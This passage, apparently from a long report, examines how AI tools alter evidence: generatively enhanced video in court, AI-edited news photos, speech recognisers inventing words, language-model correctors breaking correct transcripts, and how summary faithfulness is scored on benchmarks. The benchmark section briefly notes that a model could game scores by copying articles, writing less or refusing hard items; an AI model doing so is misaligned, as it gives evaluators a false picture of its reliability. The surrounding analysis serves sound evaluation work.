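Judge Leroy McCullogh excluded the video. Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires a party relying on a novel technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. The defence offered film-makers as that community, but the judge held that it was forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed or accepted the tool and could not reproduce its results. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that he also thought the video would muddle eyewitness testimony and could lead to a "trial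 within a trial" about the model. The jury saw the original clip and convicted Puloka, who was sentenced to life without parole.

Resch emphasises the 16-fold increase in pixels and suggests that lawyers ask how many of them the camera recorded. The answer would be about one in 16, but this is a weak objection by itself, because any enlargement on that scale, including the kinds that courts accept, computes the other 15. Cameras also compute most of their colour values. The stronger objection concerns where the new values come from.

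The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic laboratories, makes roughly this distinction. Its accepted resizing methods, as Resch describes them, copy the nearest recorded pixel or blend several nearby ones with a published formula, so another analyst can repeat the steps and get the same picture. The group warns that machine learning makes the steps hard to identify and repeat. Adjusting contrast or resizing by formula clarifies what the camera recorded, while a generative model adds detail that fits its training data. Formulas can also mislead. Heavy sharpening, for example, draws bright halos around edges, but analysts know these flaws and can trace them.

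The distinction is a little less clear for AI tools built for accuracy rather than appearance. A denoiser trained only to minimise squared error also relies on a prior, even if its mistakes look like smudges instead of crisp false detail. A laboratory would still have to test it on footage whose true content is known. The *Puloka* ruling leaves room for such testing, because it rested largely on the lack of review and acceptance. It also does not bind other courts, though Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved generatively enhanced video as trial evidence.

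Resch notes that the same tool can give different results from the same video, so a party could run it until it produced a version that helped its case. He advises lawyers to demand the software version, the settings, the number of attempts and the reason for choosing one output.

He also warns them against objecting that an enhanced video breaks the rule requiring an original. A prosecutor can answer that the original is available and the enhanced version is a duplicate, which US federal rules usually admit on the same terms. The better reply is that the enhanced version isn't a duplicate, because it doesn't accurately reproduce the original.

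### Proposed Rule 707

The committees that draft the US federal rules of evidence have been considering a general rule for machine-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707, as quoted by Law360, would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness. The court could admit it only if it met the reliability requirements of Rule 702, which governs experts. Output from basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

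Public comment on the proposed rule ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May agenda book. In June its parent committee declined to move the rule forward and sent it back for revision and further study, the law firm Proskauer reports. The American Bar Association had called the rule redundant, and the American Association for Justice had called it too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft that autumn. For now, judges have to work with the existing rules.

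Rule 707 would not have changed *Puloka*, because that case was in state court and the other side could question an expert. The rule could matter when someone plays an enhanced clip and nobody in court can explain how the software made it. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether a sharpened picture is something an expert would otherwise have to explain. The committee is working separately on deepfakes, but a rule against forgery may not cover a video whose owner admits to enhancing it.

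### "The observation holds"

On the night of the November 2026 US midterm elections, Olivia Reingold, a staff writer at *The Free Press*, went to the election party of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat. She posted a photograph on X of a woman's shoes and handbag, and said she had spotted Valentino heels, a Chanel bag and other designer items.

Viewers noticed an odd gloss on the photo, and detection tools found an OpenAI watermark (Landymore, 2026, *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters*). *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag didn't match Chanel's designs and that the shoe straps had holes that real Valentino straps lack. Reingold, the Free Press journalist, then said she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the picture. She shared the original (Defector, 2026, *Free Press Dumbass Has An AI Whoopsie*) and added that the woman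 was real and had worn those items: "The observation holds." The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quotes her defence in full.

Most of this coverage was openly hostile to Reingold, but her defence is worth testing. If she was right about both brands, a reader who believed her claim was not misled about what the woman was wearing.

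But the enhanced picture was not evidence for the claim. People tell a real Chanel bag from a copy by its stitching, proportions and fittings, which are the kind of detail that a generative model redraws. The enhanced version even counted against the claim, since a reader who knew the brands could reasonably have concluded that the woman was carrying a fake. Any support for the observation came from the original photograph and from Reingold having been there.

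Her defence also covers only the claim she chose to make. A photograph supports many others, including some the photographer never thought of. Here, readers would have been wrong about how the woman's shoes were made. That error hardly matters, but a similar one can matter a great deal when the picture shows a killing.

### Minneapolis, January 2026

In January 2026, after a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users of X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent. The face it produced spread with the name Steve Grove, though it was unclear where the name came from. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, reports that people then turned on two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had nothing to do with the shooting. News organisations identified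 the agent as someone else. The mask had hidden the agent's real face from the camera, so any face the software produced would have been a fabrication.

The second victim was Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Someone enhanced a blurry frame from a video of his death, and the result spread widely. Roley's *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* quotes one caption used to share it: "It's on video and here is a freeze frame." Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the picture with the real footage. The general shapes matched, but in the enhanced version a kneeling agent had no head or hands, and the sole of a boot had become something like a jagged rock.

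The most serious change was to the object in Pretti's right hand. Videos from several angles show him holding a phone, and an agent had taken his gun from its holster before the shooting. Briceño (2026) explains in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that the object looks like a handgun in the enhanced picture. The Department of Homeland Security had said that agents fired in self-defence after Pretti approached them with a gun, so what he was holding was central to the dispute.

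People on opposite sides used the same picture. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), and others shared it as proof that Pretti was armed. Durbin's office said that staff hadn't realised someone had "slightly edited" the image. Durbin could have used Reingold's defence, since he was right that agents had killed Pretti, but the picture still misrepresented the phone.

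A writer can defend a sentence by saying that "the observation holds", but that doesn't defend the picture that goes with it. An enhanced picture is safe for conclusions that the source already supports, but the source, brightened if necessary, can show those too. For any other conclusion, the viewer is relying on detail that may have come from the training data. Most people who shared the Pretti picture had no way to vouch for the gun, whereas Reingold was at the party and could vouch for the shoes.

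Enhancement also removes a useful warning, because blur makes viewers cautious. In August 2026, after a shooting at an In-N-Out restaurant in Idaho, a sharp picture of a man with a weapon spread online. PolitiFact traced it to a low-resolution image on Facebook and Reddit, which other users had apparently enhanced, and found no credible news article that included the picture. The low-resolution version might have prompted more people to ask where it came from.

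An agent's missing head helped fact-checkers expose the Pretti picture. Better models will make fewer mistakes of that kind, but no model can recover what the recording doesn't contain. The remaining errors, which could still include showing the phone as a gun, will be harder to notice.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Reingold asked for a brighter, sharper picture, and the edited version had new holes in the shoe straps. A conventional brightness control applies the same rule to every pixel, so it would not have added holes. A prompt-based editor such as ChatGPT typically generates a new picture from the original and the instruction, so any part can change, including parts the instruction didn't mention.

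Edits to faces matter especially because people notice tiny differences in them and read character into them. The cable channel MS NOW aired an AI-enhanced portrait of Alex Pretti that made his shoulders look broader, and critics accused the channel of making him look more handsome. MS NOW had taken the picture from the internet without knowing about the edit, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The flattery need not have been deliberate, since a model that tends to produce typical faces and bodies can easily smooth away a person's distinctive features.

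News cases don't show how often this happens, because the edits that get attention are the ones that go visibly wrong. Controlled comparisons are better evidence. Nebioglu and colleagues found re-rendering outside the edited areas, which shows that unrequested changes occur but not how many would have altered a viewer's conclusions.

To measure whether an edit alters parts of a picture it was not asked to change, a tester could request a change to one region, line the result up with the source, and have people describe what they see in the rest of each picture. Counting changed pixels would be a poor substitute for these descriptions. Requests like "sharpen this" are harder to test because they apply to the whole picture. A tester would have to list the facts that matter beforehand, such as what a man is holding, and check whether the edited picture still shows each one correctly.

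For edits to a single region, a partial remedy is to paste the original pixels back everywhere else. This makes the picture more faithful to its source, but Nebioglu and colleagues found that it also makes the edit harder to detect. Editing software that does this therefore also needs to label the part it changed.

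## How far may a transcript be cleaned up?

Writing speech down always changes it. A recording has no punctuation, so a transcriber has to decide where each sentence ends. The transcriber also has to decide whether to keep the "ums", repeated words and abandoned sentences of unrehearsed talk. Most readers prefer them removed, and removing them is usually harmless, but occasionally one of them is the only sign that a speaker was unsure.

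Transcribers work in three main styles. Suppose a witness says, "I, um, I seen him Tues-- Wednesday."

| Style | Transcript | Typical users |
|---|---|---|
| Strict verbatim | I, um, I seen him Tues-- Wednesday. | Linguists, clinicians, some legal transcribers |
| Clean verbatim | I seen him Wednesday. | Researchers, businesses, some legal transcribers |
| Edited | I saw him on Wednesday. | Parliaments, magazines |

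Strict verbatim can include more than words. Under the *CU Style Guide*, transcribers mark coughs and laughter in square brackets and write down the spoken part of any cut-off word. Clean verbatim leaves these out, and in this example it hides that the witness nearly said Tuesday. The edited version also corrects the grammar.

### What existing rules allow

Under the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, federal court reporters keep a speaker's grammatical mistakes and misstatements. They normally leave out stutters, false starts and "um", unless doing so could change what the statement means. Firms that transcribe depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before a trial, have different house styles. Parrot's *Clean Verbatim* keeps the witness's speech in full and cleans up everyone else's. Steno, a court-reporting firm, normally drops "um" and "uh" from the witness's answers too.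 The same witness could therefore sound hesitant in one firm's transcript and confident in another's.

Parrot's rule protects the right person, but the firm's own example shows that a lawyer's false starts can matter too. The lawyer says, "You said you were driving- - were you driving with the sunroof open?" and the clean version keeps only the question about the sunroof. In the deleted words, the lawyer claimed that the witness had already admitted to driving. The other side will want those words if it later argues that the question was leading or unfair.

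Hansard, the UK Parliament's official report, is an edited transcript. Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, defines it as a report that omits repetitions and redundancies and corrects obvious mistakes, but "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech" or helps to make its case (quoted in Feldman, 2025, *Unfit for Hansard?*). The idea dates back to at least 1908, when a member explained that a "full" report meant a verbatim one with the redundancies trimmed (Hansard, 1908). At that time, only ministers and former ministers could usually expect a full report, while other members were promised at least a third of what they had said.

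This definition is good because it limits deletions by their effect on meaning, but it is weaker on corrections. If a minister says "million" when she means "billion", correcting the figure helps readers who want to know the policy but hides the mistake from those who want to know whether she had mastered her brief. The definition also doesn't explain every deletion. In January 2008 the Speaker told the Commons that two heckles by members would be removed from the permanent record, though heckles, even if disorderly, are not redundant. Feldman notes that researchers have also documented removed remarks in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

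Journalists' rules for quotations are stricter. AP tells writers never to alter a quotation, even to correct minor grammatical errors, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning Quotes*. They may replace a casual slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, "with extreme caution", and if a quotation is doubtful they should drop it or ask the speaker to clarify. Unlike clean verbatim, an ellipsis shows that something is missing. AP staff also need a manager's permission to shorten an overly long pause in a news subject's recorded speech.

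One reason for the AP's strict rule against altering quotations is fairness between speakers. *Cleaning Quotes* asks why a reporter who tidies a premier's run-on sentence should not do the same for a fisherman. The objection to the rule is that quoting someone's broken English exactly can humiliate them. News Literacy Matters' *Should a journalist use direct quotations with someone whose English is poor* (2019) suggests paraphrasing or quoting only part of the sentence. Both methods follow the rule, since readers can see which words are the reporter's own.

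### Masson and the material change

American libel law is more lenient than AP's rules. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued the writer Janet Malcolm over her account of his dismissal from the Sigmund Freud Archives. Six of her quotations from him did not appear as printed in more than 40 hours of tape, though she said that some of their conversations had gone unrecorded. One had Masson calling himself an "intellectual gigolo". On the tape he said that the archives' leaders thought he was "much too junior" for them to be caught dead with.

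The Court held that deliberately altering a speaker's words counts as publishing a falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning. It rejected Masson's argument that any knowing change beyond correcting grammar is enough. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and the justices found no way to separate tidying from other changes except by asking what the words mean to a reasonable reader. Meaning includes what is conveyed by "the manner or fact of expression", so a change that keeps the facts but makes the speaker sound boastful can still be material.

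The Court also refused to protect a quotation merely because it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said, since readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer is not interpreting. It found that five of the six passages differed enough for a jury to consider. The sixth, which did not, gave Masson's reason for taking a middle name as "it sounded better", where the tape had "just liked it".

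The most useful passage for transcript editors is one that Malcolm changed mainly by deletion. On the tape, the head of the archives urges Masson to keep quiet about his dismissal because silence is honourable, and because the board might bring him back in a few years. Masson says, "Well, he had the wrong man." Malcolm cut the hint about reinstatement, so in print Masson seems to be refusing to behave honourably, when he could have been refusing a bribe.

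According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, Masson eventually lost because a later jury, though it found some of the statements false and one defamatory, did not find the recklessness that libel of a public figure requires.

The decision determines when a public figure can sue, and that standard is too low for a record that others will rely on. Its test of meaning is still a sensible minimum for any edit, although AP's outright ban, like the ban on cloning, is easier to check.

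### Why word error rate misleads

Engineers usually score speech recognisers, the programs that turn speech into text, by word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a reference transcript, normally one made by a person, and count the words it substituted, deleted or inserted:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A witness might say, "Um, I did, uh, not see, um, the driver, uh, look at his phone before, er, the car hit her." Removing the five fillers from this 20-word statement counts as five deletions, an error rate of 25%. Removing only "not" counts as one deletion, an error rate of 5%, so the transcript that reverses the testimony scores five times better than the one that tidies it.

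*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compares strict and tidied reference transcripts of the same recordings. The two contained the same intended words but differed by 12.1% on a set of recorded meetings. About 60% of the error reported for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on that set came from differences of style. On TED talks, Whisper's error rate was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference, although it missed the same 3.8% of the intended words both times.

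They propose reporting that last figure separately, as a content loss rate. This is an improvement, but the rate still gives "not" the same weight as any other word. It also ignores insertions, so a recogniser could add a false sentence without changing it. Standardising the text before scoring, for instance by deleting fillers, also causes problems. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that results vary with the method and that speakers themselves may want their words treated differently.

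Word error rate is undefined for a recording in which nobody speaks, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts how often a recogniser produces any text, since all of it would be invented.

### Words nobody said

Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text it has already written. When the sound is clear, the choice depends mostly on the sound. During a pause, the sound provides little information, so the model tends to write what usually comes next in its training data, much as an image enhancer fills a blur with detail from other photographs. To leave a silent clip blank, it has to stop before writing anything. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*,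 found that Whisper's internal state clearly separated speech from non-speech in their test clips. Its score for stopping also distinguished the two, but was usually still lower than the score for some word.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem of invented text in transcripts widely known. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper. The recordings came from 437 people in a research archive, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. When one person described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or made up details about a person's relationships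 or health.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the others. Pauses probably explain much of the gap. About 41% of the aphasia recordings' running time contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and segments with longer silences were more likely to contain invented text even after the researchers controlled for who was speaking. The true rates were probably higher, because the team found candidates by running each segment twice and looking for differences, which misses any invention that came out the same both times. By December 2023 OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 of the 187 segments that had led to inventions still did.

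Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other suppliers, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they compared the systems only on the 187 segments where Whisper had failed, so they would have missed any text the other systems invented on other recordings.

Later work shows that invented text is a wider problem. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people checked the output of seven speech recognisers, three of them Nvidia's, on recordings of company earnings calls. Each one invented text in between 21% and 44% of the segments. An ordinary user would see far lower rates, because the team picked segments on which the recognisers disagreed. Some of the invented text appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

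The inventions were also repetitive. On average, a system's ten most common inventions made up 55% of its total, and they included "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". These may look like harmless filler in an earnings call, but an invented "yeah" after a question in a police interview is recorded as an answer, and it will carry over into any report that software drafts from the transcript.

Speech recognisers can still produce text from recordings that contain no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collects the stock phrases that Whisper produces from noise so that other software can filter them out. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the clips in that study. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), fine-tuned versions of two newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files.

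The obvious remedy, training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech, has a drawback. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compared Whisper large-v3 with a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech.

| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words in room tone | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Invented words in music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
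| Invented words in other non-speech sounds | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases that the audio really contained | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The Malay version had learned to write less, whether or not anyone was speaking. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on audio without speech and on computer-generated speech that actually contained the phrases it most often invented, such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model invented words in 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still invented words in almost half of a set of real recordings without voices.

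These tests ran the models without the filters that many products add. When Borodin and colleagues put a voice detector in front of a small version of Whisper, the share of non-speech clips that produced words fell from 96.2% to 1.3%, while the system rejected at most a tenth of the real speech. Buyers of transcription services should ask for both error rates, because a deleted answer can be as damaging as an invented one and is harder to spot.

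### Language models as copy editors

Many services pass the speech recogniser's text to a language model, which corrects mistakes and removes fillers. If the model receives only the text, its corrections are guesses about what the speaker said.

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured how often those guesses do harm. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts, with or without access to the audio. When it had only the text, they told it to fix likely recognition mistakes and leave anything doubtful alone. The table shows how many correct drafts contained at least one error after correction.

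| Recordings | Corrected from text alone | Corrected with the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

Working from text alone, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In a separate test, it changed another recogniser's "oxyconosol", a garbled version of the antifungal drug oxiconazole, to "oxycontin", an opioid. A careful reader would probably have checked "oxyconosol" against the recording, but "oxycontin" doesn't look like an error.

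On the medical dictation, word error rate improved by about 0.9 points without the audio and 0.8 points with it, because repairs elsewhere outweighed the new mistakes. Since the damage didn't show in the overall score, the researchers split each change in the score into words repaired, words damaged and words inserted. Any developer with a reference transcript could do the same.

Some of the broken transcripts had only spelling changes, and the two versions had different instructions, so the audio may not account for the whole difference. Even with access to the recordings, another model, GPT Audio, broke 21.3% and 31.4% of the correct transcripts on the two sets where it did worst.

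Correction by a language model can be worthwhile when the first draft is bad. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), a language model cut the word error rate of Microsoft's recogniser from 18.4% to 12.2% on one set of medical conversations, but on another set it raised a stronger recogniser's rate from 10.2% to 12.9%. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) reports substantial gains from GPT models in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. A service should test the corrector on its own recogniser's output, because a better draft has more correct words that the corrector could wrongly change.

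Loose instructions also cause errors. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) reports that some language models, when simply asked to correct recognised speech, expanded the text, fixed the speaker's grammar or returned nothing. The paper's system checks each correction against the instructions and keeps the original text if the correction fails.

Fixing grammar is riskiest for speakers of dialects. In African American English, "he be working Sundays" means that he usually works on Sundays. A model that changes it to "he is working Sunday" turns a habit into a single occasion, which could matter to an alibi. Koenecke and colleagues mention that speech recognisers do worse for these speakers, so a corrector tends to start from a poorer draft and then push it towards standard English. Human transcribers can make the same mistake, but strict and clean verbatim styles both forbid it.

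When a transcript will be used as evidence, it is an advantage if the cleanup tool can only delete words. A simple program can then confirm that every remaining word appears in the draft in the same order, and a reviewer has only the deletions to check. *Mind the Pause* (2026), which presents a tool for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, criticises older systems because they can only delete fillers and cannot rebuild a fluent sentence. But if a tool can rebuild sentences, someone has to compare the meaning of every line with the draft.

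### When hesitation is evidence

Strict verbatim transcripts are most clearly useful to doctors. Patterns of repetition, pausing and self-correction can be signs of neurological or speech disorders, as Wagner and colleagues note, so tidying a patient's transcript may remove evidence of the disorder.

Hesitation in testimony can indicate how sure a witness is. A jury should not give "It was the, uh, the red car, I think" the same weight as "It was the red car." A clean verbatim transcript would keep "I think" but drop the "uh" and the repeated "the". Pauses are even easier to lose, because a "yes" after four seconds of silence looks the same on the page as an immediate one.

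A speaker may hesitate because they are lying or unsure, but also because they have a stammer or aphasia, or are speaking a second language. An "um" also stands out more in print than in conversation, so a strict transcript can make an ordinary speaker look evasive. For a newspaper interview about gardening, a cleaned-up transcript probably gives the fairer impression. If the reader has to judge the speaker's certainty, health or honesty, the hesitations should stay, preferably with a link to the recording.

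Ordinary speech recognisers do not reliably produce either strict or tidied transcripts. Developers usually train them on a mixture of both without labelling which is which, and Wagner and colleagues found that such a model sometimes transcribes hesitations and sometimes omits them. A machine transcript without an "um" therefore does not show that the speaker was fluent.

The same team added a switch between the two styles by training Whisper on pairs of transcripts of the same audio, one strict and one tidied. After training on English examples alone, with the original model frozen, its score for finding hesitations in German rose from 10% to 79%. The model could evidently already detect hesitations and needed only an instruction to write them down. The team also trained it to use the recording to put hesitations back into a tidied transcript, so tidying need not lose them permanently if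 somebody keeps the audio.

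## How can the faithfulness of a summary be measured?

The standard way to measure a summary's faithfulness is to break it into small claims and check each one against the source. Engineers can compare a transcript with a reference word by word, but this doesn't work for a summary, which rewords and reorders the source and leaves most of it out.

### Checking claims one at a time

Suppose an investigator writes a twenty-page report on a warehouse fire, and a language model condenses it into a paragraph. A checker, who may be a person or another language model, goes through the paragraph in four steps:

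1. Split the summary into claims that could each be true or false on their own. "The owner, who was in debt, doubled his insurance a month before the fire" contains three: he was in debt, he doubled his insurance, and he did so a month before the fire.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the report that bear on it.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total. If the report gives the insurance details but never mentions debt, this sentence scores two out of three.

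A claim can fail step 3 in two ways. It contradicts the source if the two can't both be right, as when the summary has "a month" where the report has "a year". It adds to the source if the report neither confirms it nor rules it out, as with the debt. Additions take more work to catch, because a checker can find a contradiction on one page but has to read the whole report to be sure that it never mentions debt.

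In a summary of evidence, even a true addition counts as an error. The silently corrected speed in the police report is an example, because readers will credit the investigator with a finding she never made.

### Where the method came from

Researchers used to rely heavily on counting how many words a summary shared with one written by a person. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this overlap is weak evidence that a summary is faithful. One system, summarising a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for London mayor, called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he was already mayor. Its summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 for shared words, against 66.7 for an accurate one.

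"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" sorts errors by where the material came from. An "intrinsic" error misuses something in the source, as when one system called Zac Goldsmith's rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor. An "extrinsic" error adds something from outside the source, as when a system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel. This differs a little from the division into contradictions and additions, because a summary can wrongly combine the source's own material into a claim that the source doesn't rule out.

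In "On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020), annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 articles and found that more than 70% misrepresented the article or added information that wasn't in it. Most of the errors were additions, and over 90% of those were false. The paper nevertheless argues that a summary may include outside facts if they are true and improve it. That is reasonable for a football report, where background helps the reader, but it would be a bad rule for a police file.

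Later work made the checking more precise. A claim meets the "attributable to identified sources" standard if a reader would accept it with the words "according to this source" in front of it. FActScore, a 2023 method, split machine-written biographies into individual facts and checked each against outside evidence. Most claim-by-claim checkers now work in a similar way, but check against the document being summarised.

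### Two ways to add up the verdicts

Faithfulness can be measured as the share of a summary's claims that have support, so a summary with nine supported claims out of ten scores 90%. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) explains that much research on summaries uses a stricter rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the same summary would fail. The main leaderboards apply the strict rule to each summary and then report the percentage that pass or fail.

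The strict rule suits evidence better, because one false claim can decide a case. The share is also easy to inflate. Adding ten undisputed claims, such as the warehouse's address and the date of the report, would raise the score from 90% to 95% without removing the error.

A strict rule that passes a summary only if every claim is supported penalises length. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, a ten-claim summary passes 82% of the time and a thirty-claim summary only 55%. A model can therefore improve its pass rate by writing less, so reports of the pass rate should include the average summary length.

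### Supported claims, missing facts

Both scores measure only what is in the summary. Suppose the fire report contains six key facts, and the ten-claim summary includes three:

| Key fact in the report | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The fire began in the storeroom | Yes |
| The owner had doubled his insurance a month earlier | Yes |
| He was alone in the building that evening | Yes |
| A faulty heater in the storeroom started the fire | No |
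| The sprinklers did not come on | No |
| Nobody was hurt | No |

The summary's support score is 90%, because the report supports every claim except the one about debt. Its coverage, the share of key facts that it includes, is 50%. Readers will suspect the owner of arson, although the report attributes the fire to a heater. Deleting the claim about debt would raise the support score to 100%, but readers would still suspect the owner.

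Coverage can also give the same score to summaries that leave different impressions. A summary that included the heater, the storeroom and the insurance would also score 50%, but it would not suggest arson. Averaging the two scores is worse, because it hides which one is low.

A checker could give each fact a weight according to its consequences:

Weighted coverage = total weight of the key facts included / total weight of all key facts

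If the heater has a weight of 5 and the other facts 1 each, the original summary falls to 30% and the one that mentions the heater rises to 70%. This is better, but including some facts can still make up for omitting others. A summary containing only the heater would score 50%, and so would one with everything except the heater. A summary should fail if it omits a fact whose absence reverses the conclusion.

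### Who decides which facts matter?

Someone has to draw up the list and set the weights, and those choices depend on what readers want to know. An insurer would put the heater first, the fire service might care most about the sprinklers, and a reporter writing that night would want to know whether anyone was hurt.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to measure faithfulness, in a Google benchmark for questions about images. People listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.8% and 67.7%, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on which requirement is used.

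When the automatic scoring was checked against human judgments, the pass mark for coverage was half the essential facts. The warehouse summary would score exactly that. Half may be enough for a question about a mural or a train, but it is much too low for a record of evidence.

Whoever makes the list should finish it before seeing the summary, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss whatever the summary left out as minor. For disputed events, people on both sides could contribute to the list, much as the rule of completeness gives both sides a say in which parts of a statement a jury hears.

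### The benchmarks

Developers compare models on shared tests, called benchmarks, which use automatic judges because having people read thousands of summaries is too slow and expensive. Vectara, which sells software for detecting unsupported claims, has run one of the best-known benchmarks since 2023. A model summarises a fixed set of articles, and Vectara's detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the field's usual word for unsupported content.

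The original set had about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. The leading models' scores eventually became so close that the test could no longer separate them. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). About half are complex texts, such as technical manuals.

Error rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, with 3.3% of its summaries judged unfaithful. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then new, reached 13.6%.

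The old leaderboard's rates may have looked low partly because its detector missed many unfaithful summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source a Deep Dive* reports that this free detector caught at most 37.7% of the unfaithful summaries in one collection, while the commercial version caught at least 75.8%. With the free detector, a model that wrote unfaithful summaries 10% of the time could have shown a rate below 4%. Vectara has an interest in making its paid product look good, but the comparison also makes its earlier leaderboard look less reliable.

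Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model could avoid hallucination by copying out the article, so the new Vectara prompt limits summaries to 20% of the original length. A model could also refuse the difficult articles, so Vectara publishes the share of articles each model agreed to summarise, and its top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

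FACTS Grounding covers questions and rewriting as well as summaries. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with a source document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judge models first disqualify any response that doesn't properly answer the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. The first step is meant to stop models from giving vague answers that are easy to support. For example, a financial report might fully support "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", but that sentence is useless to someone who asked why revenue fell. The step would probably not catch the warehouse summary, which answers the request fluently but leaves out the heater.

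At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In December 2025 Google kept the same prompts but changed the judges, and the top scores fell:

| Model | Share of responses judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
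| o3 | 36.2% |

These figures are a year old and predate today's leading models. Newer models don't always do better, as GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The two leaderboards also rank models differently, with Gemini 3 Pro fourth of 15 here but outside Vectara's top 25.

FaithBench, the third benchmark, tests the detectors on 75 articles, each with ten machine-written summaries labelled by people. The articles were chosen because automatic detectors had often disagreed on them, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. The labels distinguish "unwanted" errors, "benign" additions that the article doesn't mention but common knowledge supports, and "questionable" cases.

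### How often automatic judges are right

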